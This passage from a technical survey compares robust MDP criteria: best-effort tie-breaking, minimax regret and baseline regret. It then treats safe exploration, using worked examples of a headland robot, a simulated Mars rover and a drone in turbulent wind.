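Hwang and Hong's version, in the second row, still leads to the risky action. The fatal road starts in a neighbour of the state where the agent chooses, so Nature can push the agent onto the road even if it takes the safe action. Their restriction helps when the agent can move away from the danger. If the agent could go to a place with no access to the road, it would, because going there would be worth about −0.7. With the plain contamination set, going there would be worth no more than staying.

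If Nature can use only the states that the chosen action can reach under the nominal model, the agent does refuse the risky action. But the safe action has only one possible result under that model, so Nature can't change it. The agent therefore ignores any disaster that is missing from the nominal model, a drawback shared by the divergences that Ghosh, Atia and Wang use.

Using a different $R$ for each action avoids that drawback, because every action still carries some risk of an unforeseen disaster. In the example, the agent refuses the risky action if $R$ is below about 4.3% for the safe action and 10% everywhere else. The designer needs evidence to justify the difference, such as a long record of uneventful use. Zhang and colleagues allow a separate level of uncertainty for each state and action in their general definition, but use a single level for the contamination set.

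The last row applies Mannor, Mebel and Xu's cap on the number of deviations. The cap works because the agent is no longer doomed once Nature has used up its interventions. The agent refuses the risky action as long as Nature can interfere at no more than 18 steps.

Rewards that depend on the next state can also make the penalty differ between actions. If the reward for crashing a car is lower at high speed than at low speed, Nature's interference reduces the return more after the car accelerates than after it brakes. The agent then has a reason to slow down even though it can't make a crash any less likely.

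## When all policies tie in the worst case: choosing among them

With a contamination set, the penalty is the same for every action, so it cancels and the agent chooses between actions using the nominal model. Other ambiguity sets contain a model so bad that every policy has the same worst-case return, so the robust criterion gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The agent starts in a state with no reward. The first action takes it to a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and the second with probability $2\xi$. Otherwise it stays where it is. The rewarding state gives a reward of 1 per step, and after each step the agent has a 50% chance of returning to the start. The value of $\xi$ is unknown and may lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

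If the chosen action reaches the rewarding state with probability $q$, solving the two Bellman equations at $\gamma=0.9$ gives a return from the start of

$$V=\frac{0.9\,q}{0.055+0.09\,q}.$$

| $\xi$ | Always the first action | Always the second action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 2.47 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 6.21 |

At $\xi=0$ the agent can't reach the rewarding state at all. Every policy therefore has a worst-case return of 0, and every policy counts as robust. Yet the second action is better under every other model, by 75% at $\xi=0.1$. (A figure caption in the paper names the first action as the best one, but the text and the equations favour the second.)

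The same thing can happen with a failure state. Suppose the robot on the headland has two routes that earn the same reward, and the ambiguity set includes a model in which the whole headland, including the depot, slides into the sea. Under every other model, one route has a 30% chance of a fall and the other has a 1% chance. The landslip gives both routes a worst-case failure probability of 100% and the same worst-case return. A larger penalty for falling lowers both worst-case returns equally, so the robot may still take either route. Adding the landslip to the set was presumably meant to make the robot more careful, but it removed the robot's only reason to take the safer route.

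If an agent has a mentor, it could defer to the mentor when all policies tie in the worst case. Otherwise, it needs another way to choose among them.

### Best-effort policies

Abate and colleagues break ties among robust policies with a criterion from game theory. A policy strictly dominates another if its return is at least as high under every model in the set and higher under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They look for a policy that is both robust and best-effort, and prove that one exists for every state-wise rectangular set. The main reason is that any policy that strictly dominates a robust policy must itself be robust, because its return is at least as high under every model.

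When the list of models is finite, Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an easy way to find a robust policy that no other policy strictly dominates. The method is to choose, among the robust policies, one with the highest sum of returns over all the models. Any policy that strictly dominated it would have a higher sum.

The notes also have an example of a tie in which nothing is hopeless. It amounts to a box with two buttons, only one of which works. The first gives a reward of 1 if it works and the second gives 4, after which the game ends. Pressing the dud uses up one step, and the discount factor is 1/2. A robust policy presses the first button. If nothing happens, the agent knows that the second one works and can press it immediately, for a return of 2, or waste another step first, for a return of 1. Its worst-case return is 1 either way, so the delay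 is still optimal under the robust criterion.

For larger problems, Abate and colleagues narrow down the policies in three steps:

1. Run robust value iteration and keep every policy with the highest worst-case return. If only one remains, it is best-effort.
2. Among these, keep the policies whose return is highest under the most favourable model. Again, a single survivor is best-effort.
3. If several remain, compare slopes. In each state, keep the actions whose return rises fastest as the model moves away from its worst, and then those whose return falls most slowly as it moves back from its best.

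The third step works because, when the probabilities in all other states are fixed, a state's value is a ratio of two linear functions of its own probabilities. Two such ratios that agree in value and slope at both ends of a line segment agree everywhere on it. In the two-state example the second step is enough, since 6.21 is more than 4.50. The second action also has the larger slope at $\xi=0$, 32.7 against 16.4.

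The second step breaks the tie by the best case, which is strange for a cautious agent. Suppose two policies both return −1,000 in a landslip. Under two other models, the first returns 90 and 90, and the second returns −500 and 91. Neither dominates the other, so both are best-effort, and the algorithm picks the second because its best case is 1 point higher. Choosing by the sum of returns would pick the first. When failure matters, a designer should probably use the sum, perhaps with more weight on the more likely models. The chosen policy is still best-effort as long as every weight is positive.

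### What the experiments measured

Abate and colleagues tested their method on grids where a robot may slip and stay in place. It has two actions for moving in each direction, both with the same worst-case chance of slipping, but one action's chance may also be lower. That action is never worse, so a best-effort policy always takes it.

PRISM, a popular program for analysing decision processes, ignored this difference, so the robot's actions depended largely on the order in which the input listed them. On a grid of 100 squares, PRISM chose the better action in 90% of squares when that action was listed first and in 22% when it was listed second. With the researchers' own basic program, the figures were 100% and 0%.

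Adding either the second or the third step raised the figure to 100% in every test. In PRISM, the second step raised the running time from about 2 to 4 seconds on the small grid, and from about 49 to 54 seconds on a grid with 10,000 squares. In the basic program, on a grid with 900 squares, it raised the time from 163 to 274 seconds, while comparing slopes raised it only to 172. The grids have exact ties by design and no failure state (a robot that hits an obstacle starts again), so these tests show that the tie-break works but not that it prevents accidents.

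Similar ties occur outside decision processes. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) notes that most robust optimisation methods consider only the worst case and may return a dominated solution. In its facility location example, undominated solutions did significantly better outside the worst case.

### Near-ties

The best-effort rule no longer helps if a small reward breaks the tie. If the first action in the two-state example earns an immediate reward of 0.001, its return at $\xi=0$ becomes 0.01, while the second action's stays at 0. Always taking the first action is then the only robust policy, so it is automatically best-effort, and the algorithm stops at step 1. The agent gains 0.01 under the worst model and gives up about 1.05 at $\xi=0.1$.

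In a more dangerous version of the headland example, the cliff route gives a reward of 100, the inland route again gives 40, and a fall carries a penalty of 1,000. In the landslip, both routes end in a fall, so their returns are −900 and −960. The robust policy therefore takes the cliff route, however dangerous it is under the other models and however large the penalty.

Abate and colleagues leave nearly robust policies for future work. The obvious extension is to accept every policy whose worst-case return is within some tolerance of the highest, say 60, and choose among those by another rule. This would let the robot consider the inland route. But at a penalty of 1,000, a tolerance of 60 also raises the failure bound by 6 percentage points, and in a set without the landslip the robot might use that allowance to take a real risk.

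### Minimising the largest regret

Another approach is to compare each policy with what was achievable under the same model. The regret of a policy under a model is the return it loses compared with the best policy for that model. (This is the loss of one fixed policy, not a total over training.) Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, look for the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

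$$\min_{\pi}\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\big(R^{*}(P)-R(\pi,P)\big),$$

where $R^{*}(P)$ is the highest return that any policy gets under $P$.

If all policies do equally badly under some model, their regret there is zero, so that model does not affect the choice. In the two-state example, the largest regret is 0 for the second action and about 1.7 for the first. With the extra reward of 0.001, which creates a near-tie, these become 0.01 and 1.7, so minimizing the largest regret still selects the second action.

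*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) uses the same property to generate practice mazes. An adversary that minimises the agent's return tends to build mazes with unreachable goals, from which the agent learns nothing. If the adversary maximises regret instead, it gains nothing from such mazes, because no other policy would have reached the goal.

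Suppose the three models in the set for the headland are the landslip, ice that makes the robot fall from the cliff route half the time, and dry weather with no falls. In the last row of the table, which is an alternative to the dry model, the customer pays 900 extra for fast delivery.

| Model | Inland return | Cliff return | Inland regret | Cliff regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landslip | −960 | −900 | 60 | 0 |
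| Ice | 40 | −400 | 0 | 440 |
| Dry | 40 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Dry, with the bonus | 40 | 1,000 | 960 | 0 |

Without the bonus, the largest regrets are 60 for the inland route and 440 for the cliff, so minimax regret selects the inland route, whereas worst-case return selected the cliff. With the bonus, the inland route's largest regret rises to 960, and minimax regret selects the cliff despite the ice. It switches to the cliff when that route's return in dry weather exceeds 480. If the designer removed the landslip from the set, worst-case return would select the inland route with or without the bonus, so minimax regret is the riskier criterion when the bonus is present.

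Whether regret leads to caution depends on how the largest possible task return $G$ compares with the penalty $C$. Suppose one policy has the lowest failure probability under every model, as the inland route does. Its regret is then never more than $G$, so the minimax-regret policy's isn't either. Repeating the argument for the excess bound, one model at a time, gives

$$F(\pi,P)\;\le\;f(P)+\frac{2G}{C}\quad\text{for every model }P,$$

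where $f(P)$ is the lowest failure probability that any policy can reach under $P$. The excess bound covered only the worst case, so a landslip made it useless. This one still limits the avoidable danger under the other models, to 20 percentage points without the bonus. With the bonus, $2G/C$ is 200% and there is no limit.

Dennis and colleagues prove a related theorem for outcomes that are clearly successes or failures. If the gap between success and failure is larger than the differences within each, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimax regret selects such a policy. They illustrate the advantage of minimax regret over worst-case return with two policies, one that returns 0 under both models and one that returns 100 under one model and −1 under the other. Minimax regret selects the second, which seems right, but it would still do so if the −1 became −99.

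The agent takes more risk when it is allowed to randomize. Rigter and colleagues point out that an agent may need to randomize to hedge between models. Without the bonus, the best hedge is to take the cliff route on 12% of trips, which lowers the largest regret from 60 to 53 but creates a 6% chance of a fall in icy weather.

### Ties and computation under minimax regret

Policies can also tie when they are judged by their largest regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe two mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. A correct guess gains 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so the agent's largest regret is at least 1 whatever it does. In all the other mazes, regret is at most 0.9. Any policy that tosses a coin in the first two therefore minimises the largest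 regret, even if it never solves another maze. They propose fixing the agent's behaviour in the situations that arise in those two mazes, minimising the largest regret over the other mazes, and repeating the process.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, found something similar on a frozen lake with seven possible layouts of holes. All six methods they compared had a maximum regret of 1.00, and they proved that no single fixed, deterministic policy does better. If reaching the goal is worth 1, as in the standard version of the problem, even the best such policy never reaches the goal in some layout where success was possible. Preparing two policies and choosing between them once the layout is known reduced the maximum regret to zero.

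They also prove that finding the best single policy of this kind is NP-hard. Rigter and colleagues instead work backwards through the states, adding up how much each action loses compared with the best one. They describe this as exact for state-action-wise rectangular sets, but it can overestimate the regret by taking the losses in different states from different models. Suppose a robot can take a ferry at a cost of 5, or walk to a fork where each of two paths independently costs 0 or 10. If it walks and turns left, its largest regret is 10, which occurs when only the left path is expensive. The method gives 15 because it adds a loss of 5 for walking, from the model where both paths cost 10, to a loss of 10 for turning left, from the model where only the left path costs 10.

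Their policies generally had lower regret than the plain robust policy in simulations of medical treatment, disaster rescue and an underwater glider. Since they scored the policies by largest regret, we can't tell from the results which policy had fewer accidents.

### Regret against a known baseline

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, compare each policy with the one already in use, $\pi_B$, and maximise the smallest improvement:

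$$\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\big(R(\pi,P)-R(\pi_B,P)\big).$$

The baseline scores 0, so the chosen policy scores at least 0. If the set contains the true model, the chosen policy's expected return under that model is at least as high as the baseline's, so its failure probability can exceed the baseline's by at most $G/C$.

It matters that baseline regret compares the two policies under the same model. In one example, the baseline returns −10 or 10 depending on the model, and a new policy returns exactly 1 more in each case. A standard test rejects the new policy because its lowest return, −9, is below the baseline's highest, 10. A test based on baseline regret accepts it because it returns more than the baseline under each model.

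This criterion can keep an agent on a good policy but may give it no reason to switch to one. If the robot already uses the inland route, the criterion keeps it there even with the bonus, because switching would lose 440 on ice. If it already uses the cliff route, the criterion keeps it there too, because switching would lose 60 in a landslip. The criterion also doesn't break the tie in the two-state example. If the agent currently takes the first action, the smallest improvement is 0 for every policy, because no policy does better at $\xi=0$.

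Petrik and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard too, even for state-action-wise rectangular sets. It becomes easy if the designer knows exactly how the baseline behaves, because the baseline's return is then the same under every model and the criterion reduces to ordinary worst-case return. No model can then make every policy fail unless the baseline fails, so the agent can fall back on the baseline whenever every alternative looks worse.

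Their practical algorithm treats the baseline's transition probabilities as known even when they are only estimates, because most of the data usually come from running the baseline. This gives up the strict guarantee. In simulations of a website's customers, the algorithm still improved reliably on the baseline when data were scarce, whereas the nominal policy could do much worse than the baseline.

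## A simulated Mars rover: limiting the chance of getting stuck

A robot can fall back on an old policy only while it can still reach a place where that policy works. A rover at the bottom of a crater can't do this if the walls are too steep to climb. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as keeping a way back. They place a direct limit on the chance of losing that way back, rather than controlling it through the reward.

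Moldovan and Abbeel study exploration. Many learning algorithms explore by sending the agent to states it has rarely visited. The guarantees for these algorithms usually assume the decision process is ergodic, which means some policy leads from any state to any other. The agent can then eventually undo any mistake, but most physical systems would break long before it did. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) credits Moldovan and Abbeel, among others, with noticing how much standard algorithms rely on ergodicity or regular resets.

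### The safety level

Their agent has a belief $\beta$, which gives every possible model a probability, whereas an ambiguity set only lists the models. The agent leaves its home state $s_0$ and follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$ until a random recall time, when it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The recall comes with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, so at $\gamma=0.999$ the agent explores for about 1,000 steps on average. The exploration policy is safe at level $\delta$ if there is a return policy for which

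$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\big[\Pr(\text{the agent gets back to }s_0\mid\pi_o,\pi_r,P)\big]\ge\delta.$$

An agent can't get home from a failure state, so the chance that it is in one when recalled is at most $1-\delta$, whatever the reward. With the best-estimate probabilities and $\gamma=0.9$, a delivery robot that always takes the icy ramp has about a 14% chance of being wrecked by the time it is recalled. A safety level of 0.95 rules out that policy whether the ramp's reward is 4, 6 or 600. Under worst-case return, raising the reward was enough to make the robot take the ramp.

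The definition also rules out some harmless policies. A probe that reaches its destination and stays there never comes home, so it counts as lost.

Moldovan and Abbeel don't require a safety level of 1, because in most environments some very unlucky sequence of events can break the system. A robot helicopter that had to be certain of landing safely could never take off. In an earlier workshop paper, they accept a low probability of crashing for the same reason.

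They also considered Nilim and El Ghaoui's robust method, but wrote that it seemed impossible to use it to constrain safety while pursuing a separate exploration objective. The robust Bellman equation has only one value per state, but safety and exploration each need their own. Later methods do set worst-case limits on a separate cost.

Rectangularity is a problem here too. The unknown height of one square determines whether the rover can climb onto it from the west and whether it can leave to the east. In a rectangular set, Nature could make the square both too high to enter and too low to leave. An explorer also needs links between states, because it has to learn about a place before going there.

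### Three simpler definitions that fail

Only a whole policy can be safe or unsafe, so the easier approach of listing the safe states and keeping the agent inside them does not work. Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample that amounts to a rover choosing how many times to dig. Its first move has a 20% chance of trapping it and otherwise takes it to a ledge. From there it can go home or dig, and each dig has a 10% chance of collapsing the ledge and trapping it. The chance of getting home is 80% if the rover never digs, 72% if it digs once and 65% if it digs twice. If it digs forever, it is certain to get trapped. At a safety level of 0.7, the ledge is therefore safe for a rover that digs once but not for one that digs twice.

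The definition requires a single return policy that works across the belief, because a way home can exist under every model without the rover knowing which way it is. Suppose a hollow has two exits, one leading home and the other to a dead end, and the rover assigns each a 50% chance of being the right one. Any return policy then has only a 50% chance of working, even though a way home certainly exists.

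Using the average model is also a mistake. Suppose a gate is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt to get through has a 50% chance of success, so a rover that keeps trying eventually succeeds, and the policy looks perfectly safe. In reality, the rover has a 50% chance of being stuck forever. The average model treats the gate's state as if it were redrawn at every attempt, when it is actually fixed but unknown to the rover. Moldovan and Abbeel show the same error in an example with three states.

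### How the algorithm works

Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this with a return path that runs through a row of walls, each with three doors. Each door opens only if a particular statement is true, or only if it is false, and the same statement may control doors in several walls. The agent has some chance of getting home only if some assignment of true or false to the statements opens at least one door in every wall. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

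Their algorithm therefore uses a lower bound on the chance of return, which it can compute quickly. After every step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates its belief and computes the average model $p$. For each action it also computes a penalty for uncertainty,
$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\min\big(0,\;P_{sa}(s')-p_{sa}(s')\big)\big].$$
This is zero if the agent knows the transition probabilities and negative otherwise.
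2. It finds the best return policy in the average model, with a reward of 1 for getting home and the penalty for every uncertain move on the way. The resulting value $v(s)$ is never higher than the true chance of getting home from $s$ under the belief.
3. It finds the exploration policy with the highest reward, including a bonus for new information, subject to
$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big((1-\gamma)\,v(s_t)+\gamma\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\ge\delta.$$
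The factor $1-\gamma$ is the chance that the recall comes at that step.
4. It takes one action. If the policy mixes several, it takes the safest of them.

The gate is a good test of the penalty. If the gate is always open with probability $q$ and always locked otherwise, the penalty for trying it is $-2q(1-q)$. The value of the return policy then satisfies

$$v=-2q(1-q)+q+(1-q)\,v,$$

which gives $v=2q-1$. The true chance of return is $q$, so the bound doubles the chance of failure, from $1-q$ to $2(1-q)$. One of Moldovan and Abbeel's small test maps has a move that the rover could reverse with probability 0.8. The formula gives 0.6, and the rover did make the move only at safety levels of 0.6 or less. Half the penalty would have given exactly 0.8.

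### The Martian terrain

The main test was a simulation of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, based on height measurements from a satellite. Moldovan and Abbeel divided the area into squares 20 metres wide. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but up slopes of only 5 degrees. Between neighbouring squares it could therefore descend at most 20 metres and climb at most about 1.75 metres, so many moves were irreversible. A real rover would have to judge such moves itself, because it can drive about 20 metres before new instructions arrive from Earth.

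The rover explored for 15,000 steps at each safety level. Moldovan and Abbeel measured the information it gained as the drop in its height map's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

| Safety level | Information gained | Compared with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3,214 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 2.4 times |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 3.9 times |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 11.2 times |

Without a limit, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. A safety level of 1.0 was impossible, presumably because the belief used normal distributions for the heights, which give every unmeasured slope some chance of being too steep.

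The rover with no safety limit also did worst at exploring, because a rover stuck in a crater can discover little more. Among the rovers with a limit, safety traded off against exploration as usual, and the rover with the loosest limit learned nearly five times as much as the one with the strictest.

The unlimited rover failed because it planned with the average model, in which a slope it may never be able to climb looks like one that it will climb after a few attempts. If its planning had accounted for the chance of being stuck for the remaining 14,000 steps, maximising information would have given it a good reason to avoid the crater. Moldovan and Abbeel also tried a safety limit of 0.98 computed in the average model, and that rover did as badly as the one with no limit.

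The paper reports one run per safety level on one piece of terrain, which is too little evidence to check whether the rover met its safety level. Even a rover with a 30% chance of getting stuck will get through a single run 70% of the time.

### What a safety level guarantees

The safety level is an average over the rover's belief, not a worst case. Suppose the belief gives a 98% probability that the rover can climb back up a slope, and a 2% probability that the slope is loose sand that no rover can climb. Going down is safe at level 0.98, but the worst-case chance of return over the two models is zero. For ordinary terrain the average seems more useful, because a rover that avoided every place where there could conceivably be a cliff would never move.

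But the average depends on the prior, the belief the rover starts with. Suppose the only way back from a square is a climb of 1 metre, estimated from two heights that each have a standard error of 0.25 metres. The chance that the climb is more than 1.75 metres is 1.7%. The algorithm doubles this to 3.4%, so at a safety level of 0.90 the rover can go down. If the standard errors are really 0.5 metres, the chance of getting stuck is 14%, and the rover exceeds its 10% limit without any warning. An ambiguity set that leaves out the true model fails in the same way.

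The limit also applies to each plan separately. At a safety level of 0.98, the rover may cross a slope with a 2% chance of trapping it. If it gets across, it plans again and may take another 2% risk. Over 35 such slopes, its chance of getting stuck is about 51%. As with the icy ramp, the total risk approaches 100% as it crosses more slopes. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) makes the same point about any agent that keeps taking such risks and is never reset.

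A per-step guarantee allows an agent to take a risk at every step but doesn't force it to, so a rover that has finished exploring can stop. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) therefore slightly overstate the danger in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* when they warn that an agent with only this guarantee is certain to do something dangerous eventually.

Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm also treats the rover's current position as home each time it plans. If the rover slides into a crater, the crater floor becomes its new home, and the algorithm counts exploring the floor as perfectly safe, even if the rover can't climb out.

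### Later rovers

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, prove a safety guarantee for the whole journey. Their agent knows where each move leads but not whether it is safe. It predicts the safety of nearby places from noisy measurements using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error for every prediction. It enters a state only if the lower end of that margin is above a safety threshold and it can get there and back through states already classified as safe. With a chosen probability, the agent never makes an unsafe move and eventually explores everything it can safely reach.

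Moves in this world are deterministic, so visiting a state twice is no more dangerous than visiting it once. The agent can therefore use a list of safe states, which the ledge example ruled out for random worlds. The method is also pessimistic about safety while the agent pursues a different goal, much as Moldovan and Abbeel wanted.

Turchetta and colleagues tested it on 120 by 70 metres of the same Martian site. The rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. Both parts of the definition were necessary. A version that didn't check whether the rover could get back soon got stuck, and one that checked this but ignored the slopes drove over the crater's edge.

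The guarantee didn't cover this test, however. The theorem requires margins of hundreds of standard deviations, and the rover used about 1.4. Turchetta and colleagues say that this aims at safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's work. They also had to tune the model to make the rover both safe and useful. Their slope limit was 30 degrees, against 5 in the earlier simulation, although both papers cite the same engineering guide for the rover. (The guide's 5 degrees was for climbing without slipping, according to Moldovan and Abbeel.)

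Roderick and colleagues extend the whole-journey guarantee to worlds with unknown, random transitions. Their agent learns about dangerous actions from similar safe ones, as a tightrope walker might practise on a rope close to the ground. But an action counts as safe only if the agent can return from it with probability 1. If every action has a one in a million chance of breaking the robot, no action counts as safe. This problem led Moldovan and Abbeel to stop requiring certainty.

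In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes much less computation to update. On a 40 by 40 grid from the same part of Mars, their rover finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time with no violations, while an older method took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. Their guarantee covers all steps together, but it requires a known limit on how quickly safety can change from place to place, like the Lipschitz constants in the puddle experiment. They reused the limit from an artificial grid and don't report checking it against the Martian terrain.

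### Ergodic rewards

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, mainly use "ergodic" in a different sense. They call rewards ergodic if the average over many agents at one moment equals the average over time for a single agent that runs forever. A failure state usually makes the two averages differ, because the average over many agents includes those that have not failed, while a single agent that fails receives no more rewards.

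In their example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus 1 for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but each trip has a 1% chance that somebody in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

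This is mostly an objection to averaging over one trip. A destroyed robot also loses its later deliveries, so the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips. An ordinary agent with a discount factor above about 0.92 per trip would choose that route.

Their other example is harder to dismiss. A player starts with 100 and in each round stakes some fraction of their wealth on a coin toss, which adds 50% to the stake or removes 40%. The average gain is 5% of the stake, so a player who maximises expected wealth stakes everything in every round. But one win and one loss multiply that player's wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so typical wealth shrinks by about 5% per round. Average wealth still grows because a few players get extremely lucky.

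Maximising worst-case return doesn't solve this problem. If the chance of a win could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, the average gain is positive even at 45%, so the robust policy also stakes everything. Typical wealth then shrinks by about 9% per round under the worst model. With a fair coin, staking a quarter each time would make typical wealth grow by 0.6% per round. Baumann and colleagues review three methods for learning such policies. Researchers have so far tried these methods only in fairly simple environments.

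Moldovan and Abbeel's definition also misses the problem. A player with a fair coin who has dropped from 100 to 1 can get back to 100 with certainty by staking a quarter of their money each round, so the loss counts as reversible, even though the recovery typically takes about 740 rounds. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version that requires the agent to be able to return within a set number of steps. A rover with a limited battery would need that version too.

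## A drone in uncertain wind: computing the worst-case chance of a crash

An agent can also ignore reward and maximise its chance of finishing a task without disaster. The designer then doesn't have to choose a penalty for failure or rely on the bounds that linked return to failure probability on the cliff route. The probability here is a worst case over an ambiguity set, unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level.

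### Interval models

In an interval Markov decision process, every transition probability has a lower and an upper limit, as on the delivery robot's ramp. Nature chooses the probabilities within these limits, separately for each state and action. The reach-avoid objective is the probability of reaching a goal within a set number of steps without entering an unsafe state on the way.

Let $v_k(s)$ be the highest probability of success that the agent can guarantee from state $s$ with $k$ steps left. It is always 1 at the goal and 0 in an unsafe state. Everywhere else $v_0(s)=0$, because the time is up, and

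$$v_{k+1}(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v_k(s').$$

Suppose a drone has to land behind a building. It can fly through a narrow gap in one move or take a detour in two. The four states are start, on the detour, landed and crashed. Each move can succeed, leave the drone where it was, or end in a crash. The table gives the best estimates, with the ranges in brackets:

| Move | Succeeds | Stays put | Crashes |
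|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.94 (0.80–0.96) | 0.05 (0.02–0.15) | 0.01 (0.01–0.10) |
| Detour, first leg | 0.95 (0.90–0.98) | 0.04 (0.01–0.10) | 0.01 (0.01–0.02) |
| Detour, second leg | 0.93 (0.86–0.96) | 0.06 (0.03–0.12) | 0.01 (0.01–0.03) |

With one step left, only landing adds to the value, so Nature gives landing the lowest allowed probability. The value is then 0.80 at the gap, 0.86 on the second leg and 0 on the first leg.

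With more steps left, we can find the least favourable probabilities in the same way as for the delivery robot. For the gap, this gives 0.80 for landing, 0.10 for staying put and 0.10 for a crash. For the first leg it gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and for the second 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03. With two steps left, the gap is therefore worth $0.80+0.10\times0.80=0.88$, and the detour $0.90\times0.86+0.08\times0.80=0.838$. Repeating the calculation gives:

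| Steps left | Gap first | Detour first | Already on the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.860 |
| 2 | 0.880 | 0.838 | 0.955 |
| 3 | 0.888 | 0.930 | 0.965 |
| 4 | 0.893 | 0.943 | 0.966 |
| No limit | 0.895 | 0.945 | 0.966 |

With enough time, the robust policy takes the detour. A policy based only on the best estimates would take the gap, which under those estimates succeeds 98.9% of the time, compared with 97.9% for the detour.

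With only two steps left, the robust policy also takes the gap, even though the detour would halve the worst-case chance of a crash, from 11% to 5.5%. The objective scores a drone still in the air at the deadline the same as a crashed one, so near the deadline the policy accepts a higher risk of a crash for a chance of arriving in time. It would try the gap on the last step even if the drone could instead hover in complete safety.

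Because a crash is one way to fail, the guaranteed chance of success also limits the chance of a crash. But when time is short, maximising that guarantee doesn't minimise the chance of a crash. Minimising only the chance of a crash can leave the task undone, since the drone can avoid crashing by never taking off.

### Turning gusts into intervals

*Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a simulated drone in turbulence. The drone must reach a box-shaped goal area within 64 time steps without hitting any obstacles. The planner has a known model of how the drone responds to its controls, but it has no probability distribution for the wind, only a sample of gusts from a standard turbulence simulator.

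The drone's state is its position and velocity in three dimensions. The researchers divided this six-dimensional space into 25,515 regions and treated each as one state. One more state covers everything outside the mapped area, and entering it counts as a failure.

Each action aims at the centre of a region. An action is available only if, in still air, the drone could reach that point exactly from anywhere in its current region. The wind then pushes the drone off target. The planner can therefore use the same gusts for every action, adding each gust to the target point and counting how many of the resulting points fall in each region.

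If $n$ of $N$ gusts miss a region, the lower limit $\underline{p}$ on the probability of landing there solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{N}{i}(1-\underline{p})^i\,\underline{p}^{\,N-i}=\frac{\beta}{2N}.$$

A similar equation gives the upper limit. The resulting interval contains the true probability with confidence of at least $1-\beta$, whatever the wind's distribution. The study used $\beta=0.01$.

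The researchers started with 25 gusts and kept doubling the number up to 12,800. They wanted a guaranteed success probability of 75% and reached it with 3,200 gusts. They tested the policies in 10,000 simulated flights at each sample size, and the success rate was never below the guarantee. When they replaced the intervals with single best estimates, the drone succeeded much less often than the model predicted.

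The drone took a short, narrow path between the obstacles in light turbulence and a longer, safer one in heavy turbulence. A 75% guarantee is modest, since it allows up to a quarter of flights to crash or arrive late.

### How much confidence the guarantee carries

The 99% confidence applies to each interval separately, but the guarantee for the flight needs all the relevant intervals to be right. In the journal version of the study, *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) prove that the chance of at least one interval being wrong is at most $\beta$ times the number of distinct intervals. The drone model has at least 25,515 distinct intervals, so at $\beta=0.01$ this limit is far above 100% and gives no confidence in the flight as a whole.

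The journal version fixes this in a second test, in which a satellite has to dock with another and avoid a third. To be 95% confident in the whole model, the researchers set $\beta$ to about $8\times10^{-9}$. With 3,200 samples, the guaranteed success probability was 56% and the simulated probability was 74%.

The intervals widen only slowly as the confidence rises and $\beta$ shrinks. If none of 3,200 samples shows an outcome, the upper limit on its probability is 0.42% at $\beta=0.01$ and 0.85% at the $\beta$ used for the satellite.

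The guarantee has a second gap. If no sampled gust carries the drone into a region, the planner sets the probability of ending up there to zero, instead of using the upper limit from the formula. Suppose one gust in a thousand would blow the drone into a wall. There is a 4% chance that 3,200 samples contain no such gust, and the planner then treats this crash as impossible.

*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026), a software tool for the same kind of planning, avoids this problem. It uses a first batch of samples to find the likely next regions and a second batch to estimate the probabilities. It counts landing anywhere else as failure and computes an upper limit on the probability of that, even if no sample landed there. It also sets the confidence for the whole model and divides the allowed error among the intervals.

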